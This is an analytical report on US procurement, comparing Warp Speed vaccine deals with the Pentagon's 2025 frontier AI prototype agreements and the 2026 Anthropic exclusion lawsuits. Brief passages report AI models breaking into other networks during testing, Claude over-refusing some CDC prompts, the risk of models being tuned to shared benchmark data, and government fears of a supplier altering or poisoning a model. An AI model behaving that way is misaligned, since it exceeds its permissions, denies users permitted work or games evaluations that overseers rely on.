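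| Company | Award | Value | When the government paid | FDA authorisation by 27 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | July 2020 | $1.95bn | On delivery of authorised doses | Yes |
| Sanofi | July 2020 | $1.8bn | At milestones | No |
| Novavax | July 2020 | $1.6bn | At milestones | No |
| Moderna | August 2020 | $1.2bn | At milestones | Yes |
| Janssen | August 2020 | $1bn | At milestones | Yes |
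| AstraZeneca | October 2020 | $1.2bn | At milestones | No |

The three companies without authorisation held awards worth $4.6bn. The government could cancel the awards, but it would owe the companies for work they had already done. By April 2021 it had ordered 1.2 billion doses. The 700 million from the three authorised makers were enough to vaccinate 400 million people, in a country with about 265 million adults, so the other 500 million were a backup.

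Pfizer charged slightly more per dose than Moderna because it took the risk of failure. By March 2021 the government had ordered 300 million doses from each company. It had committed about $5.95bn to Pfizer, or $19.80 a dose, and about $5.3bn to Moderna, or $17.70 a dose including development money. The comparison is rough, but a premium of about $2 a dose looks reasonable because the government would have paid Pfizer nothing if its vaccine had failed.

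Paying only on delivery, as the government did with Pfizer, limits a buyer to suppliers that can finance the work themselves. Moderna received interim payments, which officials told GAO helped with its cash flow.

### The Pfizer agreement

The Army's agreement with Pfizer is public, with redactions, as Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium* (2020). It is dated 21 July 2020, six weeks after the Army asked for proposals. The Army agreed to buy 100 million doses at a fixed price of $19.50 each. Pfizer paid for the research, the trials and the preparation of its factories, and could bill only for authorised doses it had shipped. If the vaccine failed, neither side would owe the other anything.

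Under these terms the Army could check a bill by counting doses, so it had little need to audit Pfizer's costs. On the A-12, by contrast, the Navy had relied on the contractors' own estimates of their progress. But counting doses does not show whether $19.50 was a good price. The Army declared the price fair and reasonable but did not explain in its letter how it reached that conclusion.

Pfizer kept most other controls to a minimum:

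- It sent weekly production figures and copies of its FDA filings, but mostly in its own report formats.
- The Army had no general right to order it to stop work.
- The government could audit its records only after paying it, and for no more than three years after the final payment. Pfizer could ask for a private firm to do the audit, although GAO kept its own right of access.
- Pfizer owned any invention that came out of the work and gave the government no licence to use it.

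The other five companies let officials into their factories to watch production. Pfizer did not, and its representatives told GAO this was because the company had taken no development money.

Pfizer (2020) described the deal as covering up to 600 million doses. But under the agreement, each further order became binding only if Pfizer accepted it, and the two sides still had to agree on a delivery date.

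It is hard to say how much the agreement sped up Pfizer's vaccine. BioNTech had begun trials in Germany in April 2020, and both companies were already paying for the work. The agreement guaranteed them a large customer and reserved doses for Americans, but they might have finished the trials just as quickly without it. The government contributed more clearly to Moderna's vaccine. It paid for clinical trials from April 2020, and its scientists helped develop the vaccine.

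### A prototype of 100 million doses

The Army bought Pfizer's vaccine through an other transaction agreement. The Pentagon can use these agreements for prototypes, so the Army described the purchase as a prototype project in which Pfizer would demonstrate that it could make 100 million doses and ship them at –80°C during a pandemic. The label was defensible because Congress had never defined a prototype and nobody had shipped a vaccine like this on such a scale, but the project would also supply enough vaccine for 50 million people.

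The seven vaccine agreements of this kind totalled $8.9bn, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021). By March 2021, the Pentagon, HHS and the Department of Homeland Security had committed at least $12.5bn through such agreements across all Covid-19 purchases. That was about 23% of their pandemic spending, compared with 2% of their total spending in fiscal 2019.

In March 2020 Congress relaxed the remaining controls on other transaction agreements. An official below the rank of under secretary of defence could now approve an agreement worth more than $500m, and the Pentagon could notify the defence committees after signing instead of 30 days before. The Army used both exemptions for all five of its vaccine agreements and notified the committees within a week of each award. It signed three of the five before settling terms such as the total cost, then settled them within two to five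 months. On the Iraqi oil contract, some terms were still unsettled after a year.

Officials' main argument for these agreements was speed. The six that followed a Covid-19 request for proposals took a median of 54 days to award. GAO had earlier found a median of nearly ten months for 11 Pentagon prototype agreements and about nine months for 129 weapons contracts. The pandemic itself probably explains much of the difference, because officials and suppliers will rush almost any procedure in an emergency.

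The vaccine programme also provides evidence that ordinary contracts, such as Moderna's production award, could be fast. When the Pentagon wanted more of Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020, it could not extend the prototype agreement without competition, because Pfizer had not yet delivered the first 100 million doses. It began negotiating an ordinary contract that month and signed it on 22 December. By then the vaccine had authorisation and a known price, which made contracting easier.

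### Awards through a private manager

The Army told Advanced Technology International (ATI), a private company, to sign the July agreement with Pfizer rather than signing it directly. ATI manages consortia, groups of companies and universities interested in a particular field. One of these consortia had held an Army agreement since 2016 for medical defences against chemical, biological and nuclear threats, with an estimated ceiling of $10bn over 20 years.

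The Army sent its requests to ATI, which passed them to the consortium's members, checked that their proposals were complete and forwarded the proposals to the Army. Army officials chose the winners and the amounts. ATI then signed the agreements and passed on the money. Companies could join as the need arose, and an August 2020 notice listed Pfizer and Novavax as new members, according to WBGO (2020). The Army used the consortium for four vaccine agreements and one treatment agreement, at an average of 45 days each. Officials said the consortium gave them a ready pool of interested companies and standard terms to start negotiating from.

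ATI earned very little from its Covid-19 work. It waived its fixed fee, and its administrative costs on the Pfizer agreement were $97,500. But the federal spending database could record only the organisation that received the money first, so it showed ATI as the recipient of $7.2bn. Nearly all of that went to five drug companies. A search of the database for payments to Pfizer would have missed almost $2bn paid under the July agreement.

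GAO found other gaps:

- HHS recorded about $1.55bn of its agreements as ordinary contracts.
- The Pentagon and Homeland Security did not label some of theirs as pandemic spending, including $52.5m for Pfizer.
- The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, left about $520m out of the database altogether. No rule required it to report the money.

GAO was also concerned about ATI's influence on government decisions, because ATI did work closely tied to them, such as analysing the costs in members' proposals for a wearable Covid-19 detector. Federal guidance calls for extra supervision of such work, but the Army had not documented, for any of the six consortium awards in GAO's sample, whether extra supervision was needed. An Army official replied that ATI's services on the vaccine awards were not work of this kind.

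GAO made 14 recommendations and had closed 12 by 2025. Since June 2022, agencies have been able to record in the database which consortium members do the work. The agencies also discussed a standard label for agreements made in emergencies and decided it was unnecessary. GAO closed that recommendation because it had asked them only to consider a label. The two open recommendations concern guidance on supervising companies like ATI. The record-keeping problem also went beyond the pandemic, as GAO found in September 2022 that the Pentagon had no systematic way to track which consortia received its awards, according to *Audit finds lack of 'systemic approach'* (Sherman, 2022).

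### The dispute over terms

Reporters, members of Congress and advocacy groups spent months asking for the contracts. Knowledge Ecology International, an intellectual property non-profit, and the consumer group Public Citizen sued when their requests went unanswered, according to Lupkin (2020, *A Federal Coronavirus Vaccine Contract Released At Last, But Redactions Obscure Terms*). HHS began posting contracts on 25 October 2020, starting with a heavily redacted one for Moderna. The first releases left out the agreements made through ATI, which were worth more than $6bn. The Pfizer agreement was public by late November.

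The lawsuits and requests produced documents. Knowledge Ecology International's *COVID 19 Contracts Executed by the U.S. Government* lists eight contracts for vaccines and treatments, with combined upper limits of about $4.2bn.

The group's main concern was the Bayh-Dole Act, the law on inventions made with federal money. A company may own such an invention, but the government gets a free licence to use it. The government can also "march in" and make the owner license it to others, for example if the owner does not offer the product to the public on reasonable terms. Critics say an excessive price would count as unreasonable, but the drug industry disagrees. Knowledge Ecology International (2020) reported in June that four Covid-19 agreements, three from HHS and one from the Pentagon, limited or removed these rights. The Pfizer agreement explicitly excludes march-in rights. As KPBS (2020)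 pointed out, companies' efforts to narrow the march-in right suggest that they think it could affect prices.

Justifications for four of the vaccine agreements cited the freedom to negotiate custom terms, including terms on intellectual property. HHS officials said many biomedical companies would not accept standard government conditions. Officials also told GAO that the essential inventions predated Warp Speed and that they knew of no new ones the program's funding would produce. Five of the six contracts, all but Pfizer's, required a company that went bankrupt or chose to stop making its vaccine to license another manufacturer to supply the government. The clause did not cover production problems or a steep price rise, and officials were relying on competition between vaccines to keep prices down.

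The reply is convincing for Pfizer, since the government had not paid for its research and had little to bargain with. It is weaker for a company such as Janssen, which received $1.1bn for development and clinical studies. Competition seemed to hold prices down at first. The 200 million extra doses the government bought from Pfizer cost about $20 each, close to the original price.

Urgency and the need to attract companies do not explain why the contracts had to stay secret. David Mitchell, a cancer patient who founded Patients for Affordable Drugs, wanted a vaccine quickly and accepted the need for flexibility, but he told Lupkin (2020) that the government should publish the contracts. He also objected to the Trump administration's comparison of Warp Speed with the Manhattan Project, saying there was no enemy to keep the vaccine from.

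### What replaced the usual checks, and whether AI has equivalents

The vaccine programme had three safeguards that the A-12 and Trailblazer lacked. Its product was easy to measure, a regulator outside the contracting offices decided whether it worked, and several suppliers could replace one another.

These safeguards covered poor performance by the supplier, but not mistakes by the government about what it needed. In March 2020 the Army Corps of Engineers ordered a temporary hospital at Stony Brook University in New York, about a week after asking for proposals and before it had decided what the building would contain. The contractor finished the hospital, but New York never needed it, and snow, wind and mould later damaged it. By March 2021 the Corps had committed $155m, compared with an initial estimate of $101m.

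Agencies buying AI models can copy part of this approach. Developers have usually paid to train a model before the government buys access, much as Pfizer paid for its own trials, so many could afford to wait for payment until the product had passed a test. Such a test is hard to design. An agency can count requests to a model as easily as doses, but that doesn't measure the quality of the answers. For a narrow task such as transcribing recordings, officials could check a hidden sample and pay only for work that met a standard, but a general-purpose model that staff use for hundreds of jobs has no single result to check.

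AI has no close equivalent of the FDA. No American law requires a regulator to approve a frontier model before a company sells it, so the agency that wants a model normally also decides whether it is good enough. The FDA did not write the vaccine contracts, and it published its standards for a vaccine in June 2020, a month before the Army signed with Pfizer. It was not fully independent, however, because it belongs to HHS, which helped run the programme.

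Frontier AI procurement most resembles Operation Warp Speed in its supply of competing products. The Pentagon signed prototype agreements with four AI companies in June and July 2025, so it has alternatives if one of them fails or raises its price. But switching is likely to be harder than with vaccines once an agency has connected a model to its systems and trained its staff to use it.

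## The Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements with four AI companies

The Pentagon signed the first of its four frontier AI agreements, with OpenAI, on 16 June 2025. Four weeks later it announced three more, with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the department, made all four awards. According to CDAO (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows" for combat, intelligence and office work. An agentic system carries out a series of steps, such as finding records, comparing them and filing a report, rather than only answering a question as a chatbot would.

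The Pentagon used other transaction agreements, as the Army had for Pfizer's vaccine. These let it avoid the standard procurement rules without having to cite urgency or secrecy.

### Two million dollars each

Headlines put each award at $200m, but the Pentagon obligated only $1,999,998 on each. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists both figures for the three July agreements, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported in June that the Pentagon had committed the same sum to OpenAI. Firm commitments to the four companies therefore totalled just under $8m, or 1% of the combined $800m ceiling. The Pentagon would spend the full $800m only if it took up every option on all four agreements, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025).

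HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal procurement record for OpenAI's agreement, shows only about $2m obligated at the end of March 2026, nine months after signing. By then the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised the potential value by one dollar. The record may leave out money that the Pentagon paid OpenAI through other contracts.

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $10bn a year in June 2025, so the first payment of $2m was less than two hours' revenue. The company had much more to gain from becoming an established military supplier.

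### Choosing the companies

On 1 May 2025 CDAO began taking pitches for frontier AI, each with a required five-minute video, through Tradewinds, its online marketplace for AI suppliers. In its *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area*, CDAO asked for general-purpose platforms, tools for particular missions, supporting software such as testing and monitoring tools, and specialised computing. The office expected to award about $50m across several contracts in fiscal 2025, and said it might prefer companies whose products already ran on government networks.

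The four agreements probably came out of this call, though CDAO did not say so when it announced them. The timing fits, and federal data list the awards as competed through a "program solicitation". If so, OpenAI had its agreement less than seven weeks after the call opened.

The public record does not show how many companies competed. The Pentagon's list for 14 July gives the number of offers for several other awards, including four for the upkeep of an air base in Oklahoma and seven for some Army building renovations, but not for the AI agreements. Procurement data list the agreements as "full & open", but the number of bidders is marked "not applicable" in the record for OpenAI and in HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, the record for Anthropic. Without the number of losing bidders, it is unclear how competitive the process was.

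xAI's inclusion is the most disputed of the four. Its name does not appear in the official list of awards. The third company there, after Anthropic and Google, is AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, which must be xAI's contracting entity, since CDAO announced xAI's award the same day. Anyone searching the list for xAI would have missed it.

Musk had been a special government employee earlier in the year, with access to contracting and personnel data. Shortly before the award, xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about both matters. Her letter, summarised in her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), quotes a former Pentagon contracting official as saying that the xAI award "came out of nowhere" when other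 companies had been under consideration for months. According to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, she also cited reports that the Pentagon had not considered xAI for such work before March 2025. She asked whether officials had ever discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government.

This is thin evidence of favouritism. It comes from one former official and from press reports, and even a company that first came up in March did so two months before the call opened in May. But if the Pentagon had been considering the other companies for months, as the same testimony suggests, it had some idea of whom it wanted before it invited pitches. The scores and the reasons for the choice would settle much of this, but the Pentagon has not published them.

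### The law on prototype agreements

Other transaction agreements are legally binding contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that the law calls them agreements only to distinguish them from contracts under the ordinary procurement rules. Section 4022 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers agreements for prototypes and sets several conditions for their use.

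The work must first count as a prototype, a term Congress defined broadly after the Pfizer purchase. According to GAO, the definition includes a proof of concept, a model, or a "novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". An AI company can meet it by adapting an existing product to almost any military task.

The agreement must then satisfy one of four conditions:

- at least one nontraditional defence contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
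- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- at least a third of the total cost comes from outside the federal government;
- the department's senior procurement executive finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

Cost-sharing is thus only one way to qualify, and a company that counts as nontraditional need not contribute money. The procurement data for OpenAI and Anthropic record significant nontraditional participation and no outside funding. They also classify both companies as large businesses, which can still count as nontraditional.

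The law that requires competition for other purchases does not apply to prototype agreements, according to DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers. The guide still tells buyers to compete the work as far as practicable, especially if they may later want to go into production without another competition.

Approval of a prototype agreement depends on its value. Congress Docket's *A bill to modify other transaction authority, and for other purposes* summarises a Senate bill that would merge the approval levels. According to the summary, the head of the contracting office approves agreements worth $100m to $500m. Above $500m, the senior procurement executive must approve, and Congress must have 30 days' notice. In 2020, agreements at the top level normally needed an under secretary's approval, so that authority seems to have moved down the hierarchy.

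The four AI agreements total $800m, but officials apply the thresholds to each transaction separately, according to *DoW Other Transactions*, a guide by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. At $200m each, none was large enough to require notice to Congress, though a single $800m agreement would have been. The Pentagon may have signed four for another reason, since having several suppliers is useful in itself. Later options also count towards an agreement's value only if the agreement already sets their prices. Federal data put the potential value of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements at about $2m each, so the later work may have had no price when they signed. In that case, the agreements might have fallen below even the $100m threshold, despite the $200m headline figure.

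All four agreements are "fixed amount" agreements, so there are no cost claims for an auditor to check. The records also list OpenAI and Anthropic as exempt from the cost accounting standards. GAO normally gets access to a supplier's records if the government's share of the cost exceeds $5m, according to training slides from the Public Contracting Institute. A $200m agreement is far above that threshold, but the $2m that the Pentagon committed to each company in 2025 is below it.

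The last protection is for the company. Under section 4021, as published by govinfo, the Pentagon cannot be forced to release information that a company submitted while seeking such an agreement until five years after receiving it. A journalist can therefore ask for the signed agreement but may have to wait until 2030 for the company's proposal. These agreements are also missing from USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending website, according to Jack Poulson, who tracks military technology contracts in a newsletter.

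The Department of Defense's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024) proposed the first update in 20 years to the Pentagon's regulations on prototype agreements. The update would incorporate changes Congress had made since 2004, including the power to go straight from a prototype to production.

### How a pilot becomes a production order

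That power makes a $2m pilot valuable. The Pentagon gains it once a competitively chosen supplier successfully completes its prototype. The follow-on can be another exempt agreement or a standard contract. It needs its own approval, but the rule does not limit its size based on that of the original contest. A company that won its place with a five-minute video, in a call with expected spending of about $50m, could lawfully later receive an order worth billions.

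OpenAI understood from the start that the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement", as a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*). The Pentagon recorded the awards as competed, which helps keep that option open.

Even without the rule, a pilot would give its supplier a head start. The supplier's engineers learn how the military works, and its product gains approval to run on government networks. CDAO had named such approval as a possible reason to prefer a company. The rule adds a legal shortcut, so a rival with a better model in 2027 might have no competition to enter because the competition took place in 2025.

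Two older projects in GAO's September 2025 review used the shortcut:

- Microsoft adapted its augmented-reality headset for soldiers, and the Army gave it a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9bn. The headset had hardware and software faults, and the Army cut the programme back. It had obligated about $1.4bn by April 2025 and was planning to hold a new competition.
- In 2018 the Pentagon ordered a prototype of a computer system for background checks on federal staff and contractors. It was supposed to be fully running in 2019. After several delays, the agency in charge signed a production agreement in 2021, and it had obligated $324m by April 2025.

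The first case shows that a supplier can lose its position, although the Army had spent $1.4bn before it looked elsewhere. The second suggests that "successful completion" is an easy test to pass when the agency that wants the system also decides whether it has succeeded.

Of the 18 weapons programmes in GAO's sample, ten planned to return to standard contracts, two planned to keep buying successive prototypes, four had not decided, and only two planned to use the production rule. One of those two was a Space Force command-and-control system, whose officials told GAO that the rule suited them because the project was fairly small and mostly software. An AI service is more like that project than like a missile, so the Pentagon may well use the rule more often for AI than it has for weapons.

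A presidential order of April 2025 gave other transaction agreements a general preference in defence buying, and the Pentagon's later acquisition strategy calls for their use in prototyping and follow-on production where appropriate, according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026).

Having four suppliers limits the risk. If all four complete successful prototypes, the Pentagon can make them compete on price and quality for each order, although the rule does not require it to. A pilot also does not guarantee further work. Hegseth excluded Anthropic in March 2026 despite its pilot, after a dispute over how the military could use its models.

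### What the companies agreed to do

The agreements became public in part because The Intercept, a news site, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes a relationship between the companies and the Pentagon that goes well beyond the sale of software.

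The stated purpose was to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon hoped to refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. When OpenAI signed, it told DefenseScoop that every use would have to comply with its own policies, which at the time banned using its products to develop or use weapons. That ban was hard to reconcile with a project the Pentagon had publicly described as partly for "warfighting", and the limits on military use became the central dispute of 2026.

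Under all four agreements, the Pentagon could give the companies test data drawn from military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would provide access to their best models and brief officials on how those models performed and where the technology was heading. Google also agreed to give the Pentagon classified and unclassified briefings on how adversaries use AI, and to lead seminars on responsible use.

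All four companies were also to comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI, and Google's agreement has it "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI". The companies' engineers and policy staff would join officials in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through how they would respond to an imagined crisis.

Some of this is sensible, because the Pentagon had few people who understood frontier models as well as the companies did, and a supplier that knows nothing about military work will build the wrong thing. But the supplier is also helping to shape demand for its own product. KBR's planning order for Iraq's oil fields, worth about as much as each AI company received in 2025, led to the whole repair contract. This time the Pentagon has spread the advantage over four companies, so it depends less on any one of them. A fifth company that wanted to sell it a model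 would still face a strategy its competitors had helped write.

Under the ordinary rules, a company that writes the specification for a purchase generally cannot compete to supply it. Advice on strategy is not a specification, and other transaction agreements include such restrictions only if the two sides negotiate them.

The Pentagon also widened the work after signing. OpenAI's amendments of February 2026, for example, took its models onto classified networks. Later versions of the agreements contain additional deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so outsiders can see the ceiling but not everything the Pentagon is buying under it. GAO could show that orders in Iraq went beyond the scope of their contracts because it could compare the two, but nobody outside the government can make that comparison for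 these agreements.

### Companies as judges of their own risks

The most contested term requires the companies to conduct "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting what could go wrong with their own future models. The reason stated in the agreements is that the companies have advanced forecasting methods and a clear view of the next wave of technology. The Pentagon wanted to avoid strategic surprise.

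Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the justification was dubious. She said the forecasts AI companies have published so far offer little evidence and focus on risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She also pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether such companies were fit to design safeguards. She said they have a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better.

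Her point about the conflict of interest is sound. In earlier cases, the A-12's contractors and Boeing both gave the government reassuring accounts of programmes that were failing. Her complaint about speculative risks is weaker, because several of the people who warn about them most loudly have no product to sell, and a military buyer has good reason to ask about unlikely disasters.

The Pentagon also needs the companies' forecasts, because only the developer knows what it is about to release, and a buyer should want to hear any concerns the developer has early. But relying on those forecasts alone is risky. CDAO's call for pitches asked for evaluation benchmarks, monitoring tools and ways to assess risk, which other companies could supply, so the office saw some need for separate checks. However, the information-sharing terms could undermine the benchmarks. If the Pentagon gives a company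 the test data for a military task, the company can tune its model to those questions, and a high score will then be much weaker evidence that the model can do the task. The Pentagon would need to hold back a second set of questions that no supplier has seen.

### GAO's two reviews

Neither of GAO's recent reviews examined the four agreements in depth, but both covered the practices behind them. For the September 2025 review, GAO compared federal procurement data from fiscal 2021 to 2024 with the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress. It also studied the 18 weapons programmes, chosen from Army missile defence, Army long-range weapons and military space systems. GAO warns against generalising from those 18, and none was a purchase of a general-purpose AI model.

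The Pentagon obligated $62.9bn through prototype and production agreements from fiscal 2021 to 2024, 90% of it for prototypes. Obligations through production agreements grew from about $1.2bn in fiscal 2021 to $2bn in fiscal 2024. The Pentagon counts the standard production contracts that follow prototypes by hand, and the count is unreliable. GAO used the Pentagon's report to Congress for fiscal 2023 to identify 48 such contracts, but only seven were standard production contracts that had followed prototypes. Most of the others were further prototype or production agreements. Officials said they had left a field out of the form by mistake.

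The Pentagon also cannot show how well the agreements achieve their main purpose, which is to attract companies that would otherwise stay away. About 94% of the money went to agreements in which nontraditional contractors played a significant part, but a single such company, working as a subcontractor, can be enough for an agreement to count. The Pentagon does not know how much of the $59bn these companies received. Congress has ordered it to set up a way to track this.

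GAO recommended that the Pentagon systematically track standard production contracts that follow from prototypes, and the Pentagon agreed. If one of the AI agreements leads to a large standard contract, the official data may not connect the two, and Congress would have trouble finding out whether the prototype's results justified the contract.

For its April 2026 review, GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. It picked the four Pentagon purchases, with officials' help, from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. The July 2025 agreements came after the cut-off, so GAO mentions them only briefly, as an example of an agency choosing speed and flexibility at some risk to accountability. This sample, too, cannot be generalized to all AI purchases.

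Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed complained of the same six problems. They were short of technical experts, unsure who owned data and intellectual property, and held back by slow procedures. They also struggled to define requirements, test systems before and after purchase, and work out what AI would cost. Some of the consequences were concrete:

- Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs had trouble setting criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical expertise.
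- The Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share an AI system's assessments of disaster damage with state governments, because it had not obtained the rights when it signed.
- Officials on Maven, a military programme that uses AI to analyse imagery, held a two-day meeting about data rights and still wanted more training afterwards.

These systems were mostly narrower than a frontier model and were bought more slowly. An office that struggles to write data terms for damage maps will find it harder to write them for a general-purpose model that changes every few months, and the supplier's lawyers will have had more practice negotiating such terms.

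GAO mainly found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI. The government had told agencies to share these lessons through a common online library, but officials said they were not ready to contribute because their own policies did not require them to collect lessons. GAO recommended that each agency start collecting them, and all four agreed. GAO also thought it was too soon to say which way of buying AI works best. The Pentagon signed its four prototype agreements during that review, when it was not required to record lessons from them.

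## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, 2026

The prototype agreements of 2025 gave the Pentagon four suppliers of frontier AI. In March 2026 it excluded one of them, Anthropic, because the company would not let the military use its Claude models for everything the law allows. Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon wanted neither, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was over whether a supplier could rule out those uses in its contract or only the government could, through the law.

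### Any lawful use

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's policy prohibits. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page ruling that draws on the government's files.

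The demand predated the strategy. In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools, officials told Anthropic to drop all its limits on use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with information about Americans. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

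American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the two limits had applied to the Pentagon throughout. The policy for defence customers already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could not enforce the limits because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, scores each request for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. The contract terms therefore depended on officials keeping their word, or on someone inside reporting that they had not.

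Anthropic has more influence through training, which can make a model decline a request. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

### From ultimatum to exclusion

Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December 2025. Michael later testified in a written declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. In January an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit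 Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but officials took the executive's question as a warning.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its usage limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

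Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this ban on commercial activity.

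After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters, each under a different statute. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' defence work.

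### The two statutes

Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives similar powers to agencies across the government. The two statutes share much of their wording, but their differences decided the litigation.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
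|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| What the Defense Secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus an urgent national security interest if he acts before hearing from the supplier |
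| Where Anthropic sued | A federal district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), which hears challenges filed within 60 days of the notice |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell the relevant congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The U.S. Code lets him keep the basis for an exclusion secret, and if he does, neither GAO nor a federal court can review the action in a bid protest. Hegseth did not use that power, and the government filed its whole record publicly. An excluded supplier whose case stayed secret would find it much harder to show that the government's reasons were weak.

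### Why Anthropic won in California

Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, and that a company arguing openly over contract terms is not an adversary under that section. She reasoned that if refusing a term and asking awkward questions were enough, the statute would hardly limit the secretary.

She also found little support for the danger the government described. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version first. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. But it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other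 "black box" model (one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect), so its only reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

The procedure was also poor. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered milder measures, and Hegseth did not discuss any in his six letters to congressional committees. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

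Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and by giving it no notice or chance to reply. She threw out the section 3252 designation and barred agencies from carrying out the related orders. She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and said it was free to choose another supplier.

### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical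 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the 2–1 decision, which Rao joined. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude operates whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, so manipulation was a "certainty" and not just a risk. He had no reason to doubt that the company did this "with noble intentions", but he thought its motives did not matter under FASCSA. He also noted that FASCSA covers "any person", whereas section 3252 requires an adversary. On that reading, Lin could be right about section 3252 and the Pentagon could still win under FASCSA.

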